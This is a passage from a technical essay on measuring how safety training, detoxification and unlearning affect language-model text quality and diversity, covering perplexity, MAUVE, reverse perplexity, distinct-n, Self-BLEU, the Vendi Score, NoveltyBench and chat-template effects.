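Length also affects perplexity, because the first tokens of a text have little context to predict them from. Most passages shorter than 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, and longer passages had lower, steadier values. Two sentences about the emperor Nero scored 77.3 and 187.9 separately but 60.6 when joined. In *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022), a long string of nonsense placed before a short Chinese sentence lowered its perplexity from 17.21 to 5.85. Safety training often changes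 the length of answers. A refusal is usually shorter than the answer it replaces, while the RLHF models in Kirk and colleagues' instruction-following test wrote longer answers. Perplexity can therefore rise or fall for reasons unrelated to fluency.

Perplexity doesn't penalise a model for repeating stock text across outputs, because the scorer evaluates each output separately. *Open CDLM* tested 1,024 versions of one article that differed only in names and numbers. Their generation perplexity was 5.54, compared with 14.91 for real web text. In another test, 64 passages copied eight times each scored 25.7, almost the same as the 26.0 for 512 different passages, so the copying itself did not lower the score. Repetition helps a model's score only if the scorer can easily predict the repeated text.

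Refusals are stock phrases too, but not every scorer assigns them low perplexity. The base model in Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues' experiment gave fixed refusals a much higher perplexity than natural answers. A scorer that had learned to refuse would presumably give the fixed refusals a much lower perplexity than the base model did.

Changing the scorer can reverse a comparison. In the four-continuation example, with the base model as scorer, generation perplexity improved from 3.60 for the base model to 2.61 for the tuned model. If a different scorer assigns A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, the base model's outputs score 4.13 and the tuned model's score 4.84, so the same intervention appears to have made the text worse.

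### Held-out perplexity for each kind of text

Held-out perplexity avoids these problems as long as the text and the tokenizer stay the same, but a single figure for a large corpus can hide damage to a small part of it. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, looked for such damage in GPT-2 Medium. They tested four methods:

- DAPT, which fine-tunes the model on non-toxic comments
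- PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal states as it writes
- GeDi, which combines the model's probabilities with those of a smaller model
- a filter that generates ten continuations and keeps the least toxic

"Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Marginalized Voices" measured perplexity on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English, on African-American English equivalents of those tweets, and on other non-toxic tweets that contained words such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minority identities. If the tweets mentioning minority identities made up 5% of the tokens in a test set and White-aligned tweets made up the rest, overall perplexity would rise by a factor of 2.18, which is so close to 2.1 that the extra damage would be almost invisible.

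The gap between dialects widened as detoxification became stronger. Before any intervention, the model's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English. At the strongest GeDi setting tested, the ratio rose to almost 400.

Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to the methods' training data. People who label comments often misjudge African-American English as toxic, and many toxic comments are about minorities, so the methods learn to avoid the dialect and the identity words along with the abuse. Training on comments and testing on tweets probably causes part of the general rise in perplexity, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap because all the test sets were tweets.

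The difference also appeared when crowdworkers compared the detoxified models' continuations with GPT-2's for 50 prompts in each dialect. The detoxified models did consistently worse on the African-American English prompts than on the White-aligned ones, and crowdworkers preferred GeDi for staying on topic only half as often.

Held-out perplexity could not be used to measure the filter's effect, because the filter discards finished outputs and leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Held-out perplexity can also exaggerate damage, as it did at GeDi's default strength, where the values were nearly infinite because a few tokens with almost no probability are enough to inflate the average.

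A newer experiment shows why perplexity should also be reported separately for each language. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six small chat models on 1,000 harmless examples, translated into one of nine languages for each run. The training had no safety aim. Perplexity on English text showed no sign of damage. Perplexity on Irish text changed sharply after training on Irish, falling in the Gemma and Qwen models and rising in the Llama models.

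A fall in perplexity here may simply mean the model learned more Irish. Neither English perplexity nor a short version of the MMLU test was a reliable guide to safety. After training on Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure two ways a model's outputs can differ from human text. Precision is the share of the model's texts that resemble some human text, so it falls when the model writes things that people would not. Recall is the share of human texts that resemble some text from the model, so it falls when the model fails to write things that people would. To judge similarity, researchers use a language model to turn each text into a vector, and they count two texts as similar if their vectors are close enough.

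Suppose the four continuations, A to D, are four kinds of text, and a human text counts as covered if at least one output is of the same kind. The table shows the expected results for the base model, the tuned model and a model that always outputs A.

| Model | Precision | Recall with 25 outputs | Recall with 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Tuned model | 100% | 73% | 100% |
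| Always A | 100% | 40% | 40% |

Precision is perfect in every row because people write all four continuations. Recall shows the damage in the model that always answers A, but shows it in the tuned model only when the sample is small. A single output of kind C covers every human text of that kind, so with 1,000 outputs the loss disappears from the score even though A still makes up 90% of them. Recall also falls when an intervention removes insults as intended, unless researchers first remove insults from the human texts.

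### MAUVE

MAUVE also takes the proportions into account. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, start from the two KL divergences between human text P and model text Q. The forward divergence, D(P‖Q), penalises low recall, and the reverse divergence, D(Q‖P), penalises low precision. Either can be infinite, so Pillutla and colleagues compare both distributions with a mixture of the two:

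R = λP + (1 − λ)Q

D(P‖R) cannot exceed −ln λ, because R gives every text at least λ times its probability under P. For the model that always answers A, D(P‖Q) is infinite, but with λ = 0.5, D(P‖R) is only 0.19 and D(Q‖R) is 0.36. D(Q‖R) is above zero because the model gives A too often, even though A is always a good answer.

Each value of λ between 0 and 1 gives one point on a curve, with coordinates exp(−c × D(Q‖R)) and exp(−c × D(P‖R)), where c is a scaling constant. MAUVE is the area under that curve. It equals 1 if the two distributions are identical and approaches 0 as they diverge.

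Nobody can sum over all possible texts, so the software works with samples. It uses GPT-2 to turn each text into a vector, sorts the vectors into clusters, and compares how often human and model texts fall into each cluster. The score therefore depends on which features of a text the vector preserves. *Open CDLM* tested this by altering collections of 512 web passages, each 128 tokens long.

| Change to the passages | Generation perplexity | MAUVE |
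|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 0.960 |
| 64 passages, eight copies of each | 25.7 | 0.057 |
| 13 tokens in the middle replaced with text from another passage | 44.2 | 0.958 |
| Four blocks put in a different order | 49.6 | 0.954 |
| Spaces doubled | 14.3 | 0.073 |

MAUVE fell sharply when the collection lost variety, a change that perplexity missed. It barely changed when the passages stopped making sense, although perplexity detected that problem. A likely reason is that this implementation represents a passage by GPT-2's internal state at the last token, which may retain little trace of a break in the middle. Doubling the spaces distorted both scores, nearly halving perplexity and reducing MAUVE almost to zero, although the words were the same.

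*Open CDLM* proposes Kernel Text Discrepancy, which uses the internal states at all tokens to capture more of each passage. The measure was zero for real text and 0.939 for the collection of near-identical articles.

The choice of vectors can matter more than the formula. Franca and Tong found that MAUVE and three other comparison measures ranked generators almost identically when all used the same vectors. When the vectors came from a different language model, one generator dropped from second place to ninth.

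The choice of human text matters just as much when evaluating a safety intervention, because a chat model's answers differ from web pages however well it writes. A fair comparison uses human answers to the same prompts.

### Reverse perplexity

Reverse perplexity measures coverage without vectors. Researchers train a new language model on the tested model's outputs, then measure the new model's perplexity on human text. If the outputs omit something that people write, the new model doesn't learn it and predicts it badly. In the four-continuation example, a new model that learned the tuned model's outputs perfectly would score 8.86 on human text, the same as the tuned model's held-out perplexity.

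The method is most useful when held-out perplexity is unavailable or misleading. For instance, it works for Xu and colleagues' filter because it needs only the finished outputs. Its weakness is that the new model trained on those outputs makes its own errors, especially when there are few outputs.

Franca and Tong similarly fit one text compressor to human text and another to model text, then measure how many extra bits per byte each needs for held-out text of the other kind. They call the result the Jeffreys coding divergence, and lower values mean a closer match. The table shows it alongside other measures for several text generators. The last two columns give Elo ratings, which summarise wins and losses in paired comparisons. One column uses judgments from Nemotron, a large language model, and the other uses judgments from nine people.

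| Source of text | Generation perplexity | MAUVE | Coding divergence | Nemotron's rating | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 17.1 | 1.000 | – | 2553 | 1555 |
| Plaid (diffusion model) | 20.7 | 0.896 | 0.080 | 2026 | 1594 |
| Ordinary one-token-at-a-time model | 35.3 | 0.925 | 0.113 | 1681 | 1511 |
| CoBit-M (diffusion model) | 19.3 | 0.307 | 0.456 | 1691 | 1459 |
| Fixed cycle of 400 tokens | 19.6 | 0.004 | 3.972 | 679 | – |

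CoBit-M has the lowest perplexity of the trained models here but a much lower MAUVE score and a higher coding divergence. Its outputs share many more phrases with one another than the other models' outputs do. The fixed cycle of unconnected words has lower perplexity than Plaid but ranks last on every other measure that covers it.

However, the compressors learn mostly local patterns. Another artificial generator draws common words at random and then repeats the whole sequence. Its coding divergence was 0.479, hardly worse than CoBit-M's, but its MAUVE score was only 0.006.

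### Human ratings and model judges

Human ratings can contradict perplexity. In *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space*, Kwak, Kim and Hwang (2022) add a trained layer to GPT-2 that separates toxic from non-toxic text, and use it to suppress tokens more typical of toxic text. With GPT-2 XL as scorer, their method had a worse generation perplexity (159.66) than DExperts (95.58) or the original GPT-2 (59.13). Yet 45 human raters found its text more fluent and grammatical than DExperts' text, and saw no difference in coherence.

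Kwak and colleagues write that their method's perplexity was 109% higher than that of DExperts, but the overall figures differ by 67%. The 109% appears to be the increase over GPT-2 on a subset of outputs, where DExperts showed a 53% increase.

The disagreement between raters and perplexity is also less clear than it looks. Each participant rated only 20 continuations per method. Their prompts came from a set that was half toxic and half harmless, whereas the perplexities seem to come from toxic prompts. Kwak and colleagues say toxic prompts lead their method to write incoherent text. The ratings were also modest, at 3.39 out of 5 for fluency and 3.00 for coherence, where a coherence score of 3 meant a similar topic "but not fluent".

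Model judges are cheaper than human raters, but some are much better than others. Of the four that Franca and Tong tried, three ranked every artificial generator below every trained model. The fourth, MiniMax-M3, judged so many comparisons to be ties that its ratings were nearly useless. Nemotron's ratings agreed moderately well with the human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.67 over 12 trained models). The human ratings are rough, since they rest on 300 comparisons of 35-word excerpts. They put Plaid above real web text, which is unlikely to hold for longer passages.

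People and model judges can't detect a loss of variety if they see one output at a time. Nemotron rated CoBit-M slightly above the ordinary model, although CoBit-M's outputs were far more similar to one another. Franca and Tong point out that these ratings have the same weakness as generation perplexity: a model gets the highest average by repeating its best-rated text.

### Fluency and relevance after unlearning

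Unlearning provides some of the clearest examples of ruined text with low perplexity. In *ReLearn*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked an unlearned model for a fictional person's email address. The output was the word "at" repeated 128 times, with a perplexity of 1.30.

The model had been trained with gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the unwanted answers less likely. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a gentler method with the same aim. ReLearn instead trains the model on new answers that are relevant but deliberately vague. SURE is an add-on that restricts the changes to the most relevant parameters. The table shows results for Llama-2-7b-chat on questions about private information that the model should forget. The forgetting score is the share of answers that omit or contradict that information. GPT-4o rated fluency and relevance from 1 to 5.

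| Method | Forgetting | Perplexity | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 8.60 | 4.90 | 4.74 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| NPO | 0.98 | 1.67 | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| NPO with SURE | 0.98 | 9.61 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| ReLearn | 0.85 | 14.47 | 4.94 | 4.10 |

Gradient ascent would look best on forgetting scores alone, and its perplexity would seem to support choosing it. The fluency ratings show that the model forgot the private information by losing the ability to answer at all. Damage from NPO with SURE is harder to spot because the model's perplexity stays close to the original's.

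Relevance ratings can detect failures that fluency ratings miss. A model asked for a person's address could reply with a well-written sentence about the weather and score high on both forgetting and fluency. ReLearn's lower relevance score suggests that its vague replies answer the questions somewhat less well than the original replies did. All these ratings cover single answers, so they would not reveal a model that gave the same vague reply to every question.

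Multiple-choice accuracy barely reflected the collapse in fluency, evidently because choosing among four letters requires much less than writing a sentence. MMLU accuracy was 45.2% for the original model and 44.2% after gradient ascent with SURE, but three human volunteers rated the modified model's fluency at 1.02 out of 5.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues also propose an automatic Linguistic Score, which combines perplexity with two measures of vocabulary, Brunet's index and Honoré's statistic. It converts each of the three to a number between 0 and 1 and takes their harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low. For the answer that repeats "at" 128 times, the perplexity component is 0.43 and the Honoré component is almost 1. The Brunet component is 0.008 because the answer uses only one distinct word, and this lowers the combined score to 0.02.

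The Linguistic Score still depends on perplexity. On a second dataset, one variant of NPO had an average perplexity of more than a billion, which reduced its Linguistic Score to almost zero, but GPT-4o rated the variant's fluency at 3.76. A few extreme outputs can raise average perplexity that much while most of the answers remain readable.

### Why generation perplexity is still worth reporting

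Safety scores can be meaningless if a model no longer writes coherent answers, and checking for this with generation perplexity takes little compute. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four chat models on ordinary tasks and then asked them 1,840 harmful questions. One task, ARC, consists of school science questions answered with a single letter. Some models trained on it also answered the harmful questions with single letters.

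LlamaGuard, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, labeled many of these letters unsafe. For Qwen3-4B, the rate of supposedly harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7% after training on ARC. Much of that rise may come from answers that contained no information, so the figures alone don't show that fine-tuning destroyed the model's safety training. A judge that checks only whether the model complied would presumably make the opposite error and count every stray letter as safe.

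GPT-2 assigned high perplexity to these models' answers, and across the versions of Qwen3-4B, the harmfulness rate tended to rise with perplexity. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend always measuring the perplexity of a model's answers alongside its safety. Very short texts tend to have high perplexity, an effect that Wang and colleagues criticise but that probably helps here. Counting the words per answer would also have caught the single-letter answers, but not a long answer made of unrelated fragments.

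A high value can thus be a sign of incoherent answers, but short answers, an unfamiliar dialect or more varied wording can also raise it, so someone has to read the outputs to find the cause. A low value rules out very little, because a model can score low while stuck in a loop, like the one that answered "at" 128 times, or while giving everyone the same fluent reply.

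## Which diversity measures show that outputs have narrowed?

Measures of wording, such as distinct-n, show when a model reuses phrases, but they can miss that five differently worded answers make the same point. Measures of meaning can detect this, though their results depend on how an embedding model or judge rates similarity. Both kinds can miss mode collapse if researchers sample only one output per prompt. Random text also scores well on most of these measures.

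### Four sets of answers

Suppose someone asks what to do this evening, and four models each answer five times.

| Paraphrases | Suggestions | Copies | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to bed early. | You could try cooking. | Go to bed early. | Lamp seven under quickly. |
| Get some extra sleep. | You could try swimming. | Go to bed early. | Green if table Tuesday. |
| Turn in before ten. | You could try painting. | Go to bed early. | Perhaps onion north the. |
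| Have an early night. | You could try reading. | Go to bed early. | Swim blue eleven chair. |
| Catch up on rest. | You could try dancing. | You could try cooking. | Also river button from. |

The paraphrases all give the same piece of advice in different words, while the suggestions give five pieces of advice in mostly the same words. Every answer has four words, so length does not affect the scores.

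### Measures of wording

Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a set divided by the total number. The paraphrases contain 20 words, of which 19 are different because "early" occurs twice, so their distinct-1 is 0.95. The suggestions contain eight different words, and their distinct-1 is 0.40. The copies also contain eight different words and have the same distinct-1, although four of the five answers are identical.

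Distinct-n falls as a text gets longer, because more of its words are repeats. Under Heaps' law, a common description of this pattern, a text of N words contains about K × N^b different words, with b below 1. If b is 0.5, a text four times as long has half the distinct-1 score.

Expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD) corrects for length by dividing the number of different words, D, by the number expected if all C words were drawn evenly from a vocabulary of V words:

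EAD = D / ( V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C) )

If words are drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 1,000, a 20-word text contains 19.8 different words on average, and a 2,000-word text contains 865. The distinct-1 score therefore falls from 0.99 for the shorter text to 0.43 for the longer one, while EAD stays at about 1. The correction is incomplete for real text, which uses some words far more often than others.

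Self-BLEU measures overlap, so higher values mean less diversity. BLEU, originally a score for machine translation, is based on the share of a text's word sequences that also occur in reference texts. It is the geometric mean of those shares over several sequence lengths. Self-BLEU scores each answer using the other answers as references, then averages the scores. With sequences of one and two words, each of the suggestions scores √(3/4 × 2/3) = 0.71, because it shares three of its four words and two of its three word pairs with the others. Four of the copies score 1 and the fifth scores 0, for an average of 0.80.

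Some implementations instead compare the answers pair by pair. The suggestions still score 0.71, but the copies score 0.60, because only six of their ten pairs match. The set with four identical answers therefore appears more varied than the set with five different ideas.

### Measures of meaning

Embedding distance is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of answers, after a language model has converted each answer to a vector. In a hypothetical example, identical answers might have a distance of 0, paraphrases 0.2, different suggestions 0.7 and strings of random words 0.9.

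Contradiction scores come from an inference classifier like the one Kirk and colleagues used. A simple version scores each ordered pair of answers −1 if one follows from the other, 1 if they contradict each other and 0 otherwise, then averages the scores. Kirk and colleagues reported −1.54, which is outside this range, so their scale must have been different. On the simple scale, the paraphrases score −1 because they follow from one another, and the suggestions score 0 because they neither follow from nor contradict one another.

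Disagreement raises this score more than variety does. If a model answers a yes-or-no question with three versions of "yes" and two of "no", six of the ten pairs contradict each other and four agree, so the score is 0.2. Five different suggestions would score lower.

### Effective numbers, collisions and entropy

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure of the effective number of different items in a sample. Researchers put the similarities between all n answers in a matrix and divide it by n. The eigenvalues λ of the result add up to 1, like probabilities, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

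Vendi Score = exp( −Σ λ ln λ )

The Vendi Score is 1 if all the answers are identical and n, the number of answers, if none are similar. With the assumed similarities, the paraphrases have one eigenvalue of 0.84 and four of 0.04, which gives a score of 1.94. The score measures variety of meaning if the similarities come from sentence embeddings, and variety of wording if they come from shared word sequences.

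Collision probability is the chance that two answers match. Estimated from the ten pairs in each set, it is 0.60 for the copies and zero for the other sets if only identical text counts as a match. If answers that give the same advice also match, it is 1 for the paraphrases. Skobelev and colleagues also define a general form, the expected similarity between two answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Embedding distance is 1 minus this expected similarity when the embedding similarities lie on that scale.

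Token entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, averaged over positions, instead of comparing its finished answers. Suppose each word is one token, and one model gives the five paraphrases equal probability while another gives the five suggestions equal probability. The first model's only uncertainty is at the first word, and the second model's is at the last. Both have an entropy of ln 5 = 1.61 at that word and zero at the other three, so both average 0.40.

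The table shows all the scores. For token entropy, the random words come from a model that chooses evenly among 1,000 words each time.

| Measure | Direction of greater variety | Paraphrases | Suggestions | Copies | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | Higher | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Distinct-2 | Higher | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| EAD, single words | Higher | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.01 |
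| Self-BLEU | Lower | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Embedding distance | Higher | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| Contradiction score | Higher | −1.00 | 0.00 | −0.60 | about 0 |
| Vendi Score (embeddings) | Higher | 1.94 | 4.32 | 1.59 | 4.91 |
| Collision, identical text | Lower | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Collision, same advice | Lower | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Token entropy | Higher | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 6.91 |

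The measures of wording rate the paraphrases as far more diverse than the suggestions, while the measures of meaning rate them as less diverse. Token entropy does not distinguish between the two sets. Every measure in the table rates the random words as at least as diverse as the suggestions.

Measures of meaning can also disagree. The copies have a higher embedding distance than the paraphrases but a lower Vendi Score, because the Vendi Score gives more weight to the small differences among the paraphrases. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2023) adds a setting, called the order, that controls this weight. At order 0.5, the paraphrases score 2.95 and the copies 1.76. At infinite order, the score depends only on the largest eigenvalue, and the paraphrases score 1.19 and the copies 1.21. Pasarkar and Dieng recommend a low order for measuring diversity, because it responds to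 rare items, and infinite order for detecting duplicates.

### How the choice of n changes the verdict

Shao and colleagues compared their hate-speech dataset with the harmless rewrites they used for training.

| Text | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Distinct-3 | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0513 | 0.3800 | 0.7237 | 34.0 |
| Rewritten | 0.0453 | 0.3890 | 0.7415 | 35.6 |

The rewriting reduced diversity by 12% as measured by distinct-1 but raised it by about 2% on the other two measures. Shao and colleagues' explanation is that the rewriting removed rare insults and non-standard spellings but combined the remaining words in more ways. The added length explains little of the drop in distinct-1, which would have been only about 4% even if the extra text had contained no new words.

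Fine-tuning on rewritten texts can narrow a model's outputs even when the texts pass two of three diversity checks. After GPT-2 XL was fine-tuned on such texts, its outputs scored lower on all three measures, with distinct-1 falling from 0.26 to 0.16 and distinct-3 from 0.46 to 0.22.

LLaMA2-7B's outputs showed the opposite pattern under LM-Steer, one of the rival methods. Distinct-1 rose from 0.25 to 0.28, while distinct-2 fell from 0.41 to 0.35. A paper that reported only one value of n could describe either intervention as good or bad for diversity, depending on which value it chose.

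### Within one prompt and across prompts

The four sets above all measure variety within one prompt. To measure variety across prompts, researchers take one answer to each of many prompts and compare them. A model can lose variety within prompts and keep it across them, as Kirk and colleagues' largest OPT model did. Conversely, if a model refuses every request with one of twenty stock sentences, its answers to a single prompt vary, but its answers to different prompts vary no more than that.

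Embedding distance across prompts often changes little when outputs narrow, because answers to different questions have different subjects whoever writes them. Schaffelder and Gatt took 5,000 sentences from answers to a broad set of questions and found an average embedding distance of 0.97 for human answers and 0.95 for model answers. Overlap in wording showed a clearer gap. On a scale where 100 means no overlap, human answers scored 89 and model answers about 80.

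Part of that second gap may come from length, because the models' answers averaged 243 words or tokens and the human answers 79. Longer answers are more likely to share phrases with others in the collection.

### Tests against human judgment

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested whether diversity measures respond to differences in wording or in meaning. In one test, language models wrote sets of ten responses at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. In the other, crowdworkers wrote five responses that differed as much as possible, then chose one and rephrased it five times. Other crowdworkers gave each set ten diversity ratings. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 would mean a measure ordered the sets perfectly by temperature, or separated the varied sets from the rephrased ones as well as possible.

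| Task | Temperature: distinct-n | Temperature: embeddings | Temperature: people | Meaning: distinct-n | Meaning: embeddings | Meaning: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endings to a story | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Replies to a comment | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Completions of three words | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

Of the diversity metrics Tevet and Berant tested, distinct-n tracked temperature most closely but was the worst at detecting differences in meaning. They conclude that temperature mainly changes how a model says things. So if raising a safety-tuned model's temperature brought its distinct-n up to the base model's, that would be weak evidence that the model had recovered its range of ideas.

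Distinct-n still correlates somewhat with variety of meaning, because it is hard to say different things in the same words. Tevet and Berant removed this correlation by selecting 3,000 sets in which the two were uncorrelated. For the replies in that selection, people's judgments had a correlation of 0.70 with variety of meaning, and sentence embeddings had 0.60.

People also have limits as judges. In pilot tests, they struggled with more than ten responses at once and gave low diversity ratings to sets of poor quality. Tevet and Berant therefore had raters score the quality of one response first, then told them to ignore quality when rating diversity.

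*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) compared 12 diversity measures on sentences that had to contain a few given words, such as "dog", "walk" and "park". GPT-4o supplied the reference judgments, and agreed with individual human annotators on 80.6% of a sample of 70 pairs. When asked which of two sets was more diverse, GPT-4o chose the second 87% of the time, even with the order randomised, so the researchers had it score each set separately.

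On this task, Self-BLEU agreed with GPT-4o about half the time, which is no better than guessing. Distinct-4 agreed 62% to 69% of the time, depending on the model that wrote the sentences. The Vendi Score with embeddings agreed 73% to 81% of the time. But on a task of explaining why a statement makes no sense, Self-BLEU did as well as the embedding measures, at about 77%.

They also deliberately damaged some of the sentences. The table gives average scores for sets of four sentences by GPT-4-turbo, on a 100-point scale where higher means more diverse.

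| Sentences | 100 − Self-BLEU | Distinct-4 | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 79.5 | 93.0 | 26.8 |
| Two replaced by paraphrases of a third | 63.3 | 89.9 | 17.5 |
| Grammatical nonsense | 81.0 | 90.3 | 42.0 |
| Words in random order | 96.8 | 99.9 | 27.6 |

Shuffling the words produced the highest scores on the wording measures but barely affected embedding distance. Grammatical nonsense raised embedding distance instead. Absurd sentences do differ in meaning, so the measure works as designed, but few users would want that kind of variety. When both sets in a comparison were of low quality, Self-BLEU agreed with GPT-4o on only 28% of GPT-4-turbo's sets, far below chance. This is partly because the prompt told GPT-4o not to treat nonsense as diverse.

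Later studies have relied more on language models as judges. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) told its judges what counts as a meaningful difference for each type of task. Their judgments correlated at 0.90 or higher with the majority vote of 11 people, more strongly than any general-purpose diversity measure did. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), people agreed with one another less about variety of genre, tone and style than about quality. The model judge agreed with the combined human verdict on diversity slightly more often than individual people agreed with each other, perhaps because combining the ratings removes personal quirks.

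These disagreements matter less when researchers compare averages over many outputs. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared five generation methods using shared word sequences, embeddings and a model judge. All three kinds of measure led to the same conclusions about which methods were more diverse. They agreed less about individual sets of ten responses, where the judge and the word-sequence measures agreed least. All five methods were ways to get a model to write more creatively. An intervention that narrows meaning but not wording, as happened with the Olmo 3 models, could still make the measures disagree.

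### NoveltyBench

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts how many useful alternatives a model offers. It uses 1,100 prompts that each have many valid answers, with 1,000 taken from real conversations with ChatGPT and 100 written for the benchmark. Each model answers each prompt ten times at temperature 1.

A model's distinct score is the number of different answers among k samples, and is unrelated to distinct-n. Two answers count as different if someone who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so a story with new character names but the same plot does not count as different. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of answers, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the rest. They report an accuracy of 79% in the main text and 71% in the appendix, so the counts for individual prompts are rough.

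The benchmark's second score, utility, also takes quality into account. It assumes that a user asks for another answer with probability p, set to 0.8, and gains nothing from an answer equivalent to an earlier one. If u_i is the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10, then

utility = (1 − p)/(1 − p^k) × Σ p^(i−1) u_i

where the sum includes only answers that differ from all earlier ones. If every sensible answer in the example has a quality of 8 and every random string a quality of 1, the suggestions score 8.00, the copies 3.35, the paraphrases 2.38 and the random words 1.00. Unlike the measures in the earlier table, utility puts the random words last.

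The table shows results for some of the 20 models tested.

| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.04 | 2.67 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Llama 3.2 1B gave the most varied answers of the 20 models, but many were evidently poor, since its utility was below GPT-4o's. Gemma 2 2B scored well on both variety and utility. The NoveltyBench website lists the same utilities but distinct scores exactly 1.00 higher for every model, which suggests that the two versions count answers differently, though the ranking is the same. All the models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

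Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 prompts they had written. When asked for the best car to buy in 2023, they named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers shown in the paper. Rewording the prompt or asking for unique answers increased diversity only slightly. Asking repeatedly for a different answer, with the earlier answers kept in the context, brought three leading models up to roughly the human level of diversity.

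Zhang, Diddee and colleagues acknowledge that variety isn't always desirable. A user who asks twice for the best car may want the same advice both times, and consistency matters more in medicine or law. But a narrow distribution is wrong for a die roll.

### The effect of chat templates

A chat template is the set of markers that software puts around a user's message to separate it from the model's answer. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, found that the template alone can make a model's answers much less varied. They ran five instruction-tuned models on nine tasks, with the full template and with only the instruction. For six tasks, they measured the embedding distance between ten answers to each of 512 prompts. For the other three, they measured the entropy of the topics, places or books that the answers mentioned. The table gives embedding distances for one task,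 completing short stories.

| Model | With template | Without template |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Removing the chat template increased diversity in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. Plain labels such as "user" and "assistant" also reduced diversity, though less than the full template did. With the template, token entropy was lower over the first 50 tokens, and raising the temperature restored less diversity.

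Answers without the template were also worse. When a reward model chose the best of up to 32 answers to each question, the model won more often with the template at every number of samples. But a model fine-tuned without any template did even better, and its answers were about as diverse as those the first model gave without the template. The lower quality may therefore come from prompting a model in a format it did not see during fine-tuning.

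Researchers usually run base models without a template and safety-tuned models with one, so comparing them mixes the effect of the training with the effect of the template. Running the tuned model with and without the template would show how much of the difference the template causes.

### What a fair comparison needs

Both models should generate at the same temperature and with the same rule for discarding unlikely tokens, because Tevet and Berant's results show that distinct-n closely follows temperature. Answers should also have similar lengths. One way to ensure this is to cut them all to the same number of tokens, but that hides any differences after the cutoff.

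The number of samples must also match. Twenty-five suggestions of the form "You could try ...", each with a different activity, have a distinct-1 score of 0.28, compared with 0.40 for the five in the example. The Vendi Score and the NoveltyBench count instead tend to rise as researchers draw more samples, and neither can exceed the number drawn.

Detecting narrower outputs requires at least one measure of variety in wording and one of variety in meaning, both calculated among outputs to the same prompt and then averaged across prompts. A separate measure of quality is needed to show whether any extra variety is useful.

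A diversity comparison needs a target, usually human answers to the same prompts. The base model is a convenient reference, but it may be too varied or too repetitive. In Skobelev and colleagues' programming test, one untuned model's programs were only 0.74 times as similar to one another as human programs were, so some loss of diversity would bring that model closer to the human level.

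## How much of the lost diversity is lost capability?

The answer depends on the task. In programming tests, much of the variety lost in post-training (all the training that turns a base model into an assistant) is wrong answers. On a test of following instructions, most of the lost variety was among valid answers. Post-trained models also get worse at things that a test with one answer per question can't detect, such as finding a rare solution in many attempts or giving two answers in a requested ratio.

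Some researchers think most of the lost diversity was bad text. Base models produce a lot of off-topic or broken text, which raises almost every diversity score, and removing it loses nothing useful. Others think training also makes good answers rarer and weakens abilities that depend on having a range of them. Both effects can occur in the same model.

### Counting only usable answers

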